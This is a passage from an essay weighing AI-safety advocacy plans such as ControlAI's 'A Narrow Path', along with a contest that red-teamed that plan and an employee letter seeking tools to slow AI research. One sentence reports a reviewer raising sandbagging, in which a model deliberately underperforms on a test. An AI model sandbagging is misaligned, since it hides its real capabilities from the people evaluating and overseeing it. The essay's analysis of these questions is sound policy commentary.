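- The introduction claimed that people can create AI able to rival humanity. The footnote led to an article by somebody who had given ChatGPT an IQ test in 2023.
- It claimed that superintelligence might cost only tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, and cited nothing.

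The reader accepted the other two claims, that companies call superintelligence a matter of "when" and that world leaders and scientists acknowledge the danger. A second reader disputed the claim about companies because one of its two sources was a personal essay by an Anthropic employee and both were full of phrases like "I expect". If the second reader is right, only one of the four claims had adequate support.

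This was a quick check by one person of a few paragraphs. The checker thought that the unsupported claims might well be true, and that the text was about as reliable as other advocacy on AI. The IQ test hardly matters, since no policy in the plan depends on it. The cost estimate matters more, because many more companies and governments can afford to try to build superintelligence if it costs $10 billion than if it costs $500 billion, and that makes a ban harder to enforce.

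The other test was of the policies themselves. In June 2025, Apart Research, which runs short research contests, held one in which entrants "red teamed" *A Narrow Path*, attacking the plan to find its weaknesses. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* preserves the summary of an entry by Gideon Daniel Giftson T, who went through six of the plan's policies and found vague definitions, technically unsound capability rules, an unfair licensing system, no planning for very unlikely disasters, and too few incentives for states to sign the treaty. A reviewer praised the entry for raising the problem of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

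The entrant proposed supervising chips from the factory onwards and stopping the development of general AI until researchers have better tools for analysing it. The entrant concluded that even with these changes, nobody could guarantee 20 years without superintelligence, the standard ControlAI set for itself.

One entrant's work, dated a day after the contest, and one reviewer's comment provide little scrutiny. Still, the complaints about capability rules and incentives are valid, because ControlAI can't measure "human level" and Phase 0 calls for countries to act before their rivals do.

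### Asking for brakes

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter signed by AI company employees, asked for the means to slow automated AI research, which is less than a ban. The letter would also fail most of the six tests, but officials can start developing the tools it requests without first defining superintelligence or deciding how dangerous it is.

The tools would be much the same as those in MIRI's Off Switch, but people who oppose a halt could also support building them. Someone who puts the risk of disaster at 2%, for instance, might reasonably want a halt to be possible and still oppose one. That probably helps explain why the letter got so many signatures from people at companies that a ban would stop from pursuing their main goal.

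Campaigners for a ban can object that a government with the tools to slow AI development may never use them. Rivals would have to agree when to slow down and by how much, and every month of delay would bring stronger models. This is a fair worry, but a ban needs the same tools, which nobody currently has.

### Whether campaigning helps the research

Miotti's theory is that countries won't spend money and diplomatic effort on preventing superintelligence until their leaders understand the danger. If so, briefing lawmakers is the first step towards funding the inspection equipment and capability tests that the plans need. The theory is plausible, but there is little evidence yet that any lawmaker's interest has led to research funding. The clearest benefit so far is better drafting. ControlAI had to write a bill that a parliament could debate, and the resulting rule on automated research is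 better than its 2024 version.

Campaigning can also do harm, because a minister who believes a campaign's claims has less reason to fund research that would test them. A campaign has to say that its measures would work. ControlAI, for example, says that Phase 0 would hold for 20 years if governments carried it out properly. A researcher who wants a grant to study the same question has to start by saying that nobody knows the answer.

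Companies are another difficulty, because researchers need access to chips and data centres to test their methods. Nvidia has little reason to help a project whose stated purpose is to shut down part of its market. It did adopt software that tracks its chips, but under pressure over smuggling to China. Researchers who work on chip monitoring may therefore do better to present it, accurately, as useful for export controls, for slowing AI development and for a ban.

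Advocates can still do honest research. Rahman's simulation exposed a weakness in his own employer's treaty. ControlAI could commission a similar study of its 20-year target and involve the lawyers and economists that a short contest couldn't.
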